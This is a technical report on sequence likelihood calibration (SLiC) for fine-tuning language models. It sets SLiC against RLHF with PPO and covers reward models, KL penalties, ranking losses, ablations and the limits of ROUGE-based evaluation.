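# Sequence likelihood calibration for language models: SLiC, SLiC-HF and rejection-sampling optimization

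## Background: likelihood training, human preferences and PPO before 2022

Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) is a family of methods for fine-tuning language models that researchers at Google began to publish in 2022. Each method takes a model that can already do a task, such as summarizing a document, and trains it further to make better responses more probable than worse ones. In *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022) ranked responses by how closely they resembled a reference text. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) ranked them by human preference. A third method, statistical rejection sampling optimization (RSO), changed which responses the model trains on.

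In SLiC, a model is calibrated if its probabilities put responses in the right order. This is a narrower meaning than in forecasting, where a calibrated forecaster's 70% predictions come true 70% of the time. Translation and summarization researchers had known for years that ordinary training often gets this order wrong, and by 2020 OpenAI had a working but resource-intensive remedy, reinforcement learning from human feedback.

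### Sequence likelihood and supervised fine-tuning

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt $x$ and whatever it has written so far. The sequence likelihood of a whole response $y$ is the product of its token probabilities. Since products of many small numbers become unmanageably tiny, people usually work with the sum of the logarithms:

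$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A three-token response with token probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has a likelihood of 0.18 and a log likelihood of about −1.71. Each additional token adds a negative term to the log likelihood, so long responses tend to score lower than short ones regardless of quality.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a model pretrained on a large general corpus and trains it further on prompts for the task, usually with one reference response each. The loss is the negative log likelihood of the references, summed over the dataset. Every method in this report starts from a model trained this way, called the SFT model.

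A model could learn how probable each response should be from the relative frequencies of many responses to the same prompt, but Zhao, Khalman and colleagues point out that most datasets hold only one. The likelihood loss raises the probability of that response and never compares two plausible ones. Whether the model ranks a good paraphrase of the reference above a fluent summary with wrong facts therefore depends entirely on how it generalizes. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) noted in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the loss does not distinguish between inventing a fact and picking the wrong synonym, and that it rewards the model for imitating bad references as well as good ones. The model also continues human-written text in training, but in use it continues its own text, including its mistakes.

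Stiennon and colleagues took pairs of summaries sampled from a 6.7-billion-parameter SFT model and checked how often the summary with the higher log likelihood was also the one a human labeler chose. The two matched 54.3% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice and 56.9% for always picking the longer summary. Labelers agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. On samples from a smaller 1.3-billion-parameter model, the likelihoods did somewhat better, around 59% to 62%, so the signal is weak but not absent. Likelihood also favored shorter summaries in the same data, with the longer summary of a pair having the higher likelihood only about a quarter of the time.

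### What beam search exposed

The mismatch between probability and quality first became obvious in decoding, the step that turns a model's probabilities into text. Beam search builds a response from left to right and keeps only the $n$ most probable partial responses at each step, where $n$ is the beam size. A wider beam considers more candidates and tends to find more probable text, which would also be better text if probability tracked quality.

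Widening the beam in beam search improves translation quality only up to a point. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, tried a range of beam sizes on eight language pairs and found that quality peaked and then fell in almost every case. The best beam size ranged from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian. Quality fell mainly because wider beams produced shorter translations. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) gave the effect its name.

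In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) built an exact search to test how bad translations get when the search has no limit. Each added token lowers the log likelihood, so their algorithm could discard any partial translation that already scored below a finished one. This made it feasible to find the most probable German translation for each of 2,169 English sentences. For 51.8% of them, it was the empty string. BLEU, which scores overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100, was 2.1 with exact search and 30.3 with a beam of 10. The beam of 10 had missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences, and the system was usable only because of those misses. With a bigger, heavily optimized model, the empty string was still the most probable translation for 25.8% of sentences.

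Practitioners used workarounds such as length normalization, which divides the log likelihood of a response by its length, or by some function of its length, before comparing candidates. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports that this, together with a penalty for leaving parts of the source untranslated, raised BLEU from 30.3 to 31.4. Length normalization helps with length but not much else. On the subset of sentences where Stahlberg and Byrne could run the comparison, exact search with length normalization scored 36.4, against 37.0 for a plain beam of 10.

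Repetition needed a separate fix. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) reported that when a model always chose the most probable next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its output were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. The common fix came from *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017), which set a token's probability to zero whenever it would complete a three-word sequence already in the summary. By 2020, according to *Discriminative Adversarial Search for Abstractive Summarization* (2020), the best summarizers that wrote their own sentences used both this blocking and a length penalty.

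Researchers disagreed about the cause. Some blamed the way models normalize probabilities one token at a time, and others blamed noisy training data. Zhao, Khalman and colleagues attributed the problem to having only one reference per prompt. The Google translation paper found that the two decoding corrections made less difference after the model was trained further on a score for the whole sentence, which fits the view that training is at fault.

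### Preference pairs and reward models

Training on whole responses requires a way to score them. Summarization researchers had long used ROUGE, which counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with a reference. A summary therefore gets no extra score for being better than the reference. ROUGE agreed with Stiennon and colleagues' labelers only about 57% of the time on samples from SFT models, and about 50% of the time, or chance, on samples from the team's best model.

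Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the formula with human judgment. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI developed the method for language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). The 2020 study refined it on the same kind of data, Reddit posts whose writers had added their own "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") summary. Stiennon and colleagues reduced the full collection of about 3 million posts to 123,169 by removing duplicates, unsuitable topics and posts with summaries shorter than 24 or longer than 48 tokens. About two thirds of the remaining posts concern relationships, so the subject matter is narrow.

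The first step is to collect preference pairs. A labeler reads a post and two summaries and picks the better one. The published dataset has 64,832 such comparisons. The summaries came from many sources, including the Reddit authors, several generations of SFT models and earlier models trained on human feedback. Most pairs got a single label, and labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time, so the labels are quite noisy.

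The second step is to fit a reward model, which reads a post and one summary and outputs a number $r(x, y)$. Stiennon and colleagues took the SFT model and added a new final layer that produces this number. To connect scores to choices they used the formula that statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper. The probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between the scores:

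$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose one summary scores 1.2 and the other 0.7. The gap is 0.5, and $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.62, so the model predicts that 62 people in 100 would choose the first. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeler's choice, which is 0.47 if the labeler chose the first summary and 0.97 if they chose the second. The second case produces a larger update, which moves the two scores closer together. Adding the same constant to every score does not change the predicted probabilities, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the reference summaries average zero.

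### PPO, the KL penalty and the target policy

The third step trains the language model to write summaries that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general reinforcement learning algorithm in which the model being trained is called the policy. The policy writes a summary for each post in a batch, and the reward model scores the finished summaries. Another network, the value function, estimates the expected score at each token. PPO then raises the probability of tokens that led to better results than expected and lowers the probability of tokens that led to worse ones, while limiting how much each update can change the policy. The cycle repeats with new summaries, for a total of 1 million in the 2020 study.

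Without a constraint on the policy, this process goes wrong because the reward model only approximates human judgment. It learned from a limited set of summaries, and a policy trained against it for long enough will drift toward text that the reward model overrates. The reward then keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls, which is called over-optimization. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that even with a perfect reward, maximizing reward alone has a degenerate solution in which the model gives all its probability to the one highest-scoring response.

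The standard remedy is a penalty on distance from the SFT model. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over responses that the policy writes, of the policy's log likelihood minus the SFT model's. With $\pi$ for the policy and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ for the SFT model, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{SFT}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

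The KL strength $\beta$ sets how much reward is needed to justify a given departure from the SFT model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still gives this KL-penalized objective as the typical one for RLHF.

Ziegler and colleagues noted that the best possible policy for this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x) \, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

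Here $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, and $\pi^*$ is the target policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof, with $\beta$ included, that $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective. Taking logarithms of the formula and solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log \pi^* - \beta \log \pi_{\text{SFT}} + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this into the objective cancels the SFT terms and leaves $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$.

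A toy case with three possible responses shows how much depends on $\beta$:

| Response | SFT probability | Reward | Target, β = 0.5 | Target, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.0 | 0.28 | under 0.001 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.38 | under 0.001 |
| C | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.34 | over 0.999 |

At the larger penalty coefficient, the SFT model's probabilities still matter a lot, but at the smaller one the highest-reward output gets nearly all the probability, which is the collapse the penalty was supposed to prevent.

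Two later methods build directly on this formula. Direct preference optimization (DPO), from 2023, uses it to train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. RSO draws samples from an estimate of the target policy. Ziegler and colleagues had earlier used sampling to estimate the target policy's expected reward, in a test with an automatic sentiment score as the reward. They sampled many continuations from the original model and reweighted them by $\exp(r/\beta)$, but this required too many samples when the target was far from the original model. Korbak and colleagues note that choosing a target distribution and approximating it are separate problems. PPO is one way to approximate the target, and sampling is another. The simplest sampling method discards unacceptable outputs and tries again.

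### The 2020 results

In Ziegler and colleagues' first attempt at summarization, labelers chose the model's TL;DR summaries over the human references 96% of the time, but the model mostly copied whole sentences from the posts. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and labelers in a hurry could check for copying quickly. For the 2020 study, OpenAI collected labels in large batches, trained its labelers closely and monitored them throughout. Labelers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

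The new policies did much better in human comparisons, which are easier to trust. Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO model's summaries to the human references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times its size. The 6.7-billion-parameter PPO model still beat the references about 65% of the time after a correction for length.

Correcting for length matters because the PPO models had learned to write longer summaries, and length accounts for about a third of the 6.7-billion-parameter model's gain over its SFT counterpart. The reward model was also biased toward longer summaries. When a person improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the improved version higher less than two thirds of the time, while human judges picked it about three quarters of the time. Any method that trains on these preferences can inherit the bias, so raw win rates on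 TL;DR are somewhat suspect.

Stiennon and colleagues also produced the standard demonstration of over-optimization. They trained a series of policies against an earlier reward model with weaker and weaker KL penalties. Labelers' ratings of summary quality rose at first and then fell, until higher predicted reward went with worse summaries. The KL divergence is also sensitive to the penalty coefficient $\beta$. In one set of 1.3-billion-parameter runs, halving $\beta$ from 0.10 to 0.05 increased the divergence from 3.8 to 19.0. The two main models used 0.05.

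Best-of-N sampling, a much simpler procedure than PPO, draws N summaries from the SFT model and keeps the one with the highest reward, without further training. At the same average reward, labelers found best-of-N and PPO summaries about equally good, and the best-of-N policy stayed closer to the SFT model. However, best-of-N has to generate N samples for every answer.

PPO instead uses its extra compute during training. Fine-tuning the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days, with a reward model and a value function of the same size as the policy. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues considered PPO hard to reproduce well, so for their PPO baseline in 2023 they used summaries that OpenAI had already released.

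## SLiC in 2022: ranking a model's own candidates by similarity to a reference

Unlike PPO, the first version of SLiC needs no reward model, value function or new samples during training. Zhao and colleagues sample responses from the SFT model once and rank them by similarity to existing references.

### From the SFT model to the calibrated model

SLiC adds a third stage after pretraining and fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues used PEGASUS, a Google family of summarization models in which an encoder reads the prompt and a decoder writes the response. They fine-tuned a PEGASUS model in the ordinary way. Then they went back over the same training prompts and used the SFT model to write several candidate responses to each one, usually 15, by beam search. They scored every candidate for similarity to the reference. Finally they resumed training from the SFT weights with a new loss:

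$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum \big[\, L^{\text{cal}} + \lambda \, L^{\text{reg}} \,\big]$$

The sum runs over the prompts in a batch. The calibration loss $L^{\text{cal}}$ pushes the candidates' likelihoods toward the order of their similarity scores. The regularization loss $L^{\text{reg}}$, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the model from drifting too far from what it learned in fine-tuning.

SLiC requires no new human writing or labels, because the training prompts already come with references. Decoding happens only once, before the calibration stage begins. The drawback is that the candidates come from the SFT model, and the calibrated model may stop producing similar text as training proceeds.

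Earlier two-stage systems trained a second model to pick the best candidate from a pool, so both models had to run at test time. SLiC trains the generating model itself to rank candidates, so it is the only model needed at test time.

### Scoring a candidate against the reference

The similarity score adapts BERTScore (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019), a metric that compares each token of a candidate text with each token of the reference. It uses vectors that represent each token in its context instead of checking for exact matches. In tests on the outputs of 363 translation and image-captioning systems, BERTScore agreed with human judgments better than existing metrics did.

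BERTScore needs a separate model, BERT, to produce the vectors. Zhao and colleagues take them from the decoder of the model they are training. For every token, the decoder computes a hidden state, a list of 512 to 1,024 numbers that depends on the token, the prompt and the text so far. Write $\hat{e}$ for the hidden states of a candidate $\hat{y}$ and $\bar{e}$ for those of the reference $\bar{y}$. For spans of $n$ tokens, the score computes

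$$P_n = \frac{1}{|\hat{e}|}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\; \hat{e}_{i:i+n}^{\top}\,\bar{e}_{j:j+n}, \qquad R_n = \frac{1}{|\bar{e}|}\sum_{j}\max_{i}\; \hat{e}_{i:i+n}^{\top}\,\bar{e}_{j:j+n}$$

Each product is a cosine similarity, which is 1 when two spans point in the same direction. $P_n$ (precision) finds the best match in the reference for every span of the candidate and averages the results. It is low if the candidate contains material that the reference lacks. $R_n$ (recall) finds the best match in the candidate for every span of the reference, so it is low if the candidate leaves things out. The score combines the two and adds up four span lengths:

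$$F_n = \frac{2 P_n R_n}{P_n + R_n}, \qquad s(\hat{y}, \bar{y}; x) = F_1 + F_2 + F_4 + F_8$$

Suppose a candidate has two tokens and the reference has three. The first candidate token has similarities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 to the reference tokens, and the second has 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8. The best matches for the candidate's tokens are 0.9 and 0.8, so $P_1$ is 0.85. The best matches for the reference's tokens are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, so $R_1$ is 0.70, and $F_1$ is about 0.77. BERTScore compares only single tokens, but SLiC's score also compares longer spans, so a candidate scores higher if it makes the same points in the same order as the reference.

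Zhao and colleagues used a hidden-state score instead of ROUGE, the obvious choice, mainly because they were going to evaluate with ROUGE, and training on the same metric would have invited over-optimization. In 2017, researchers had trained a summarizer on ROUGE by reinforcement learning and got summaries that were not always readable. The hidden-state score also takes the prompt into account, whereas ROUGE compares only the two texts. It takes very little compute because the model produces hidden states anyway.

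### Four calibration losses

Zhao and colleagues tried four ways to turn the similarity scores into a training signal. They write the margin as $\beta$, but the formulas below use $\delta$.

The rank loss uses two randomly chosen candidates for the same prompt. The one with the higher similarity score is $\hat{y}_+$ and the other is $\hat{y}_-$.

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \max\big(0,\; \delta - \log P_\theta(\hat{y}_+ \mid x) + \log P_\theta(\hat{y}_- \mid x)\big)$$

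This is the hinge loss used in support vector machine classifiers. It falls linearly as the better candidate's log likelihood rises relative to the other's, and it is zero once the difference reaches $\delta$. The similarity scores determine only which candidate is $\hat{y}_+$.

The margin loss keeps the scores in play by multiplying $\delta$ by the difference between them:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = \max\big(0,\; \delta\,[s(\hat{y}_+) - s(\hat{y}_-)] - \log P_\theta(\hat{y}_+ \mid x) + \log P_\theta(\hat{y}_- \mid x)\big)$$

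For example, if $\delta$ is 10 and candidates A and B have similarity scores of 2.6 and 2.2, the rank loss reaches zero when A leads B by 10 in log likelihood, while the margin loss reaches zero at a lead of 10 × (2.6 − 2.2) = 4. In this example, the SFT model initially gives B a higher likelihood than A.

| log P(A) | log P(B) | A's lead | Rank loss | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −14 | −12 | −2 | 12 | 6 |
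| −12 | −15 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| −11 | −16 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| −10 | −20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

If the scores had been 2.60 and 2.58, the margin loss would have reached zero at a lead of only 0.2, while the rank loss would still have needed 10. So the rank loss pushes two nearly equal candidates apart as hard as it pushes apart a good one and a bad one. A lead of 10 makes response A as a whole about 22,000 times as probable as response B. Over two 50-token summaries, that is 0.2 per token, so the average token in A is about 1.2 times as probable as the average token in B.

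The list-wise rank loss uses all the candidates at once. Sort them by similarity score, best first, so that $\hat{y}_i$ is the candidate in position $i$:

$$L_{\text{list}} = \sum_{i<j} \max\big(0,\; \delta\,|i-j| - \log P_\theta(\hat{y}_i \mid x) + \log P_\theta(\hat{y}_j \mid x)\big)$$

Each candidate has to lead the next one in the list by $\delta$, the one after that by $2\delta$, and so on. With 15 candidates there are 105 pairs, and the best candidate has to lead the worst by $14\delta$.

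This loss comes from *BRIO*, a summarization method that Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) published about six months before SLiC. They found that BART, a pretrained model fine-tuned for summarization, gave the best of its own candidates a higher probability than the worst only 54.8% of the time. Training with their loss raised this to 79.6%. BRIO ranks candidates by ROUGE and normalizes their log likelihoods for length, while SLiC uses the hidden-state score and plain log likelihoods.

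The expected reward loss has no margin. It rescales the candidates' probabilities so that they sum to one, and then takes the average similarity score under those probabilities, with a minus sign so that training increases it:

$$L_{\text{reward}} = -\sum_i s(\hat{y}_i)\, \frac{P_\theta(\hat{y}_i \mid x)}{\sum_j P_\theta(\hat{y}_j \mid x)}$$

If three candidates have scores of 2.0, 2.6 and 2.2 and rescaled probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their weighted average score is 2.22. Moving all the probability to the second candidate would raise it to 2.6. Training a model to raise this average has a long history in language processing, where it is called expected risk minimization, and *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2017) had already applied it to neural translation models.

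### Two regularizers

The first option for $L^{\text{reg}}$ is cross-entropy on the reference, which is simply the fine-tuning loss again:

$$L^{\text{reg}}_{\text{ce}} = \sum_t -\log P_\theta(\bar{y}_t \mid \bar{y}_{<t}, x)$$

The cross-entropy regularization term keeps the model good at predicting the reference while the calibration loss reorders the candidates by likelihood. It also needs no second copy of the model, as Zhao and colleagues pointed out in the 2023 SLiC-HF paper.

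The alternative is a KL penalty, which compares the model being trained with the frozen SFT model, $P_{\text{SFT}}$:

$$L^{\text{reg}}_{\text{kl}} = \sum_t P_\theta(\bar{y}_t \mid \bar{y}_{<t}, x)\, \log \frac{P_\theta(\bar{y}_t \mid \bar{y}_{<t}, x)}{P_{\text{SFT}}(\bar{y}_t \mid \bar{y}_{<t}, x)}$$

The penalty formula in Zhao and colleagues' paper has a term only for the reference token at each position, whereas a full KL divergence would sum over every token in the vocabulary. They describe the penalty as a distance between distributions, so the printed formula is probably shorthand for the full sum.

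SLiC's penalty constrains the model less than PPO's KL penalty because it is computed only at positions along the reference, whereas PPO's is averaged over the policy's own responses. The model could greatly change how it continues some other summary, and neither of SLiC's regularizers would directly penalize that.

### The ablations

Zhao and colleagues compared these options using the 500-million-parameter PEGASUS model on four summarization datasets: CNN/DailyMail (news articles with bullet-point summaries), XSUM (BBC articles with one-sentence summaries), RedditTIFU-long (informal stories summarized by their writers) and SAMSum (chat dialogues summarized by linguists). For each dataset, they took the geometric mean of three ROUGE scores, which are based on shared words, shared two-word sequences and the longest common subsequence. They then averaged the results across the four datasets.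 The gains below are percentage increases in that average over the SFT model.

| Calibration loss | Candidates per update | Uses the size of the scores | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | two | no | 4.27% |
| Margin | two | yes | 3.63% |
| List-wise rank | all | no | 3.49% |
| Expected reward | all | yes | 3.47% |

The SFT model averaged about 32.2, so the rank loss added about 1.4 points. The gain varied widely by dataset. ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, rose from 26.84 to 30.34 on the Reddit stories but only from 47.23 to 48.11 on XSUM.

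Zhao and colleagues compared the four losses to test whether it helps to use the size of the score difference, or to compare a whole list of candidates instead of pairs. Neither seems to help. They conclude that the relative order of the candidates matters more than the absolute values of their similarity scores. This makes sense if the scores are only rough. A candidate that scores 2.6 is probably better than one that scores 2.2, but there is no good reason to believe that this gap is exactly twenty times as important as the gap between 2.60 and 2.58. The margin loss relies on such ratios, while the rank loss ignores them. The two pairwise losses also need less memory, because each update involves two candidates instead of 15.

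The evidence for this is fairly weak, though. Among the list-based losses, using order alone was better by only 0.02 points. The rank loss led because of its results on XSUM and SAMSum. It was about level with the list-wise loss on CNN/DailyMail and came last of the four on the Reddit stories. Tuning may also affect the results as much as the choice of loss. Three of the comparison groups in the appendix include a row with the same settings (expected reward loss, hidden-state similarity, 15 beam-search candidates, cross-entropy and a fixed learning rate), yet the gains are 3.20%, 3.70% and 3.96%. This spread probably arises because the researchers held the remaining hyperparameters constant only within each group, but it is almost as wide as the 0.8 points between the best loss and the worst.

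It is safer to conclude that all four losses work and that the rank loss is the simplest. *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning* had also reported that the sequence-level losses it compared performed about equally well.

The choice of regularizer also made little difference. With the rank loss, cross-entropy gave a gain of 4.06% and the KL penalty 4.09%. Without a regularizer, the gain was still 3.48%, about 85% of the full effect. The regularizer probably matters little because the rank loss falls to zero, and the updates stop, once every better candidate leads by $\delta$.

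In BRIO, by contrast, Liu and colleagues found that a model trained on the contrastive loss alone could no longer generate text and could only pick among another model's candidates. Their best result came from adding a little cross-entropy, with a weight of 1 against 100 for the contrastive loss. Raising the contrastive weight to 1,000 gave worse results. The two methods differ in loss, base model and ranking signal, so it is hard to say which difference explains the different results. SLiC's result does not show that the regularizer can always be dropped, and the RSO paper later tested a range of weights for it.

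Replacing the hidden-state score with ROUGE raised the gain only from 3.20% to 3.26%, even though the gain was also measured in ROUGE. Using the model's token embeddings, which represent a word the same way wherever it occurs, cut the gain to 1.64%, so the context in the hidden states does matter.

Zhao and colleagues also compared three ways to generate candidates from the SFT model: beam search, diverse beam search, which splits the beam into groups and penalizes similarity between them, and nucleus sampling, which draws each token at random from the most probable ones. Beam search did best on average, with a gain of 3.70%, against 3.51% for nucleus sampling and 3.26% for diverse beam search. Researchers who trained separate reranking models, by contrast, had found that more varied candidates help.

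None of this tests whether fresher candidates help, but BRIO provides some evidence. Liu and colleagues used their trained model to write new candidates and then trained on those. ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail rose from 47.78 to 48.01, a small gain after the first round had added 3.5 points to BART's score. They also gained about 1.5 points from training on only 100 examples, so the decoding stage can be kept small if compute is limited.

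Apart from the similarity function, the choice of which SFT checkpoint to start from had the largest effect. Checkpoints are copies of the model saved during fine-tuning, and practitioners often keep the one with the best ROUGE. Zhao and colleagues got a gain of 3.96% from that checkpoint and 4.93% from the one with the lowest perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts the held-out references token by token. Most of the difference came from CNN/DailyMail. Their final recipe starts from the lowest-perplexity checkpoint, decodes candidates with beam search, and trains with the rank loss and the KL penalty.

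### Decoding without the workarounds

Zhao and colleagues tested whether calibration fixes the problem with wide beams by decoding with 1 to 20 candidates and keeping the most probable one. The table gives ROUGE-1 on the two datasets where wide beams hurt the SFT model's results most. Only the SFT model had the benefit of length normalization.

| Beam size | CNN/DailyMail, SFT | CNN/DailyMail, calibrated | RedditTIFU, SFT | RedditTIFU, calibrated |
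|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.11 | 45.72 | 27.78 | 30.00 |
| 2 | 44.54 | 46.46 | 27.75 | 30.24 |
| 5 | 44.78 | 46.72 | 26.88 | 30.25 |
| 10 | 44.58 | 46.81 | 25.51 | 30.31 |
| 20 | 44.33 | 46.90 | 24.10 | 30.02 |

On the Reddit stories, the SFT model lost more than 3 points as the beam widened, while the calibrated model lost none. The calibrated models' quality levels off after 5 or 10 candidates, and on the Reddit stories it drops slightly at 20, so Zhao and colleagues overstate a little when they describe it as increasing monotonically with the number of candidates. The SFT model had no real problem with wide beams on XSUM and SAMSum.

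The results with nucleus sampling are perhaps more telling, because likelihood is used there only to choose among random samples. On the Reddit stories, choosing the most probable of 20 samples from the SFT model lowered the score from 25.33 for a single sample to 21.87. After calibration on nucleus samples, the same choice raised the score from 29.85 to 31.04.

BRIO had shown the same reversal with much wider beams. Widening the beam from 4 to 100 lowered BART's ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail from 44.29 to 42.79 but raised BRIO's from 47.78 to 48.23. Two groups found this with different base models and different ranking signals, so this part of the case for calibration looks solid.

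Calibration made length normalization nearly irrelevant. Turning it off lowered the SFT model's average score by 5.15%, with ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail dropping from 44.74 to 39.37. The calibrated model gained 3.42% over the SFT baseline with length normalization and 3.31% without it. The similarity score penalizes candidates that leave out parts of the reference, so calibration plausibly teaches the model directly not to prefer summaries that are too short.

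Repetition also fell. Zhao and colleagues measured the share of outputs in which a word or sequence of words appears twice in a row. On the Reddit stories, this rate was 0.90% for the SFT model with length normalization, 0.03% for the calibrated model without length normalization, and 0.09% for the human references. On SAMSum, it fell from 0.20% to zero. These rates were low to begin with, so fixing repetition can't account for much of the improvement in ROUGE.

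### Model size and the eight test tasks

Calibration might only fix a weakness of small models, so Zhao and colleagues calibrated PEGASUS models with 50 million, 200 million, 500 million and 2 billion parameters, this time with the expected reward loss. The table shows ROUGE-1 averaged over the four summarization datasets, with a beam size of 5.

| Parameters | SFT model | Calibrated model |
|---|---|---|
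| 50 million | 39.93 | 41.76 |
| 200 million | 42.21 | 43.63 |
| 500 million | 43.21 | 44.72 |
| 2 billion | 44.05 | 45.69 |

Calibration added 1.4 to 1.8 points at every size, with no downward trend after the smallest model. In this range, calibration helped about as much as moving up one model size. The calibrated 200-million-parameter model beat the 500-million-parameter SFT model, and the calibrated 500-million-parameter model beat the 2-billion-parameter SFT model. The largest language models in 2022 had hundreds of billions of parameters, so the experiment provides little evidence about models of that size.

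A calibrated model benefits from extra candidates, so one can use additional compute at test time to decode more candidates instead of running a larger model. The encoder reads the prompt once, and only the decoder's work grows with the number of candidates. A CNN/DailyMail article averages about 700 words and its summary about 50, so decoding a few more candidates adds little compute compared with using a larger model. On that dataset, the calibrated 200-million-parameter model with a beam of 2 reached a ROUGE-1 of 45.97, compared with 45.55 for the calibrated 500-million-parameter model with a beam of 1. The returns diminish beyond about 10 candidates.

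For the final results, Zhao and colleagues pretrained the 2-billion-parameter model for five times as long and applied the recipe to eight tasks. Four were the summarization datasets. The others were SQuAD QG (writing a question that fits a passage and an answer), MSMARCO NLG (answering a query from several passages), WebNLG (turning database entries into prose) and CommonGen (writing a sentence that uses a given set of concepts). They fixed the margin at 10 and the product of $\lambda$ and the learning rate at 0.00001, and tuned only the learning rate for each task. The table shows ROUGE-2, which counts shared two-word sequences, for every task except SQuAD QG and MSMARCO NLG, where it shows ROUGE-L, as earlier work did.

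| Task | Previous best (parameters) | SFT model, 2 billion | Calibrated model, 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 23.55 (340 million) | 21.91 | 24.18 |
| XSUM | 27.1 (268 billion) | 26.77 | 27.09 |
| RedditTIFU-long | 10.98 (340 million) | 10.12 | 11.13 |
| SAMSum | 29.60 (20 billion) | 29.21 | 29.88 |
| SQuAD QG | 52.13 (110 million) | 52.59 | 53.28 |
| MSMARCO NLG | 69.77 (unknown) | 70.73 | 71.06 |
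| WebNLG | 55.40 (20 billion) | 52.97 | 55.52 |
| CommonGen | 37.40 (20 billion) | 36.17 | 38.49 |

Calibration improved the score on all eight tasks, and the calibrated model matched or beat the previous best on each. On XSUM it tied with a model more than a hundred times its size, and on SAMSum, WebNLG and CommonGen it beat one ten times as large. On SQuAD QG and MSMARCO NLG, the SFT model was ahead of earlier work even before calibration. The previous best on CNN/DailyMail was BRIO, which got within a point of SLiC with about a sixth of the parameters. The MSMARCO NLG and CommonGen figures come from validation rather than test data, and the split behind the earlier Reddit result is unknown.

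### No human raters

Every quality figure here is an automatic overlap score. Zhao and colleagues did not have people compare the calibrated model's outputs with the SFT model's, so it is uncertain how much better the text became for a reader. Training on the hidden-state score instead of ROUGE doesn't settle this, because both measure similarity to the same reference and neither rewards a candidate for improving on it. The two also gave almost identical results in the ablation. XSUM's reference summaries sometimes contain information that is not in the article, so ranking candidates by similarity to them can reward the model for making things up.

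Nobody seems to have had people rate the outputs of SLiC's 2022 models, but there is good evidence about BRIO, which trains on the same principle. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) collected 100 recent articles from CNN and 100 from the BBC, and had three people judge the summaries of each article. The summaries came from BRIO, a prompt-following model called T0, and a 175-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-3. As far as the researchers knew, GPT-3 had never been trained specifically to imitate these datasets' reference summaries.

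| | Best of the three, CNN | Worst, CNN | Best of the three, BBC | Worst, BBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIO | 36% | 24% | 20% | 56% |
| T0 | 8% | 67% | 30% | 29% |
| GPT-3 | 58% | 9% | 57% | 15% |

BRIO nevertheless had a higher ROUGE-L than GPT-3 on the standard XSUM test articles, 41.0 against 20.6. People who picked BRIO's summaries of BBC articles as the worst often complained of misleading or incorrect information, as one would expect from a model that learned to resemble XSUM's references.

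GPT-3 was several hundred times larger than BRIO, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method. BRIO was also at a disadvantage on the BBC articles. XSUM uses the first sentence of each article as the summary and removes it from the article, so BRIO had never trained on complete articles, and Goyal and colleagues had to replace about 30% of its first attempts because of their poor quality. The three raters unanimously chose GPT-3 as best for fewer than 30% of the articles. Still, these limits can't easily explain why raters preferred GPT-3 when it scored 20 ROUGE points lower, so the ROUGE gains in SLiC's tables are weak evidence of what readers would prefer.

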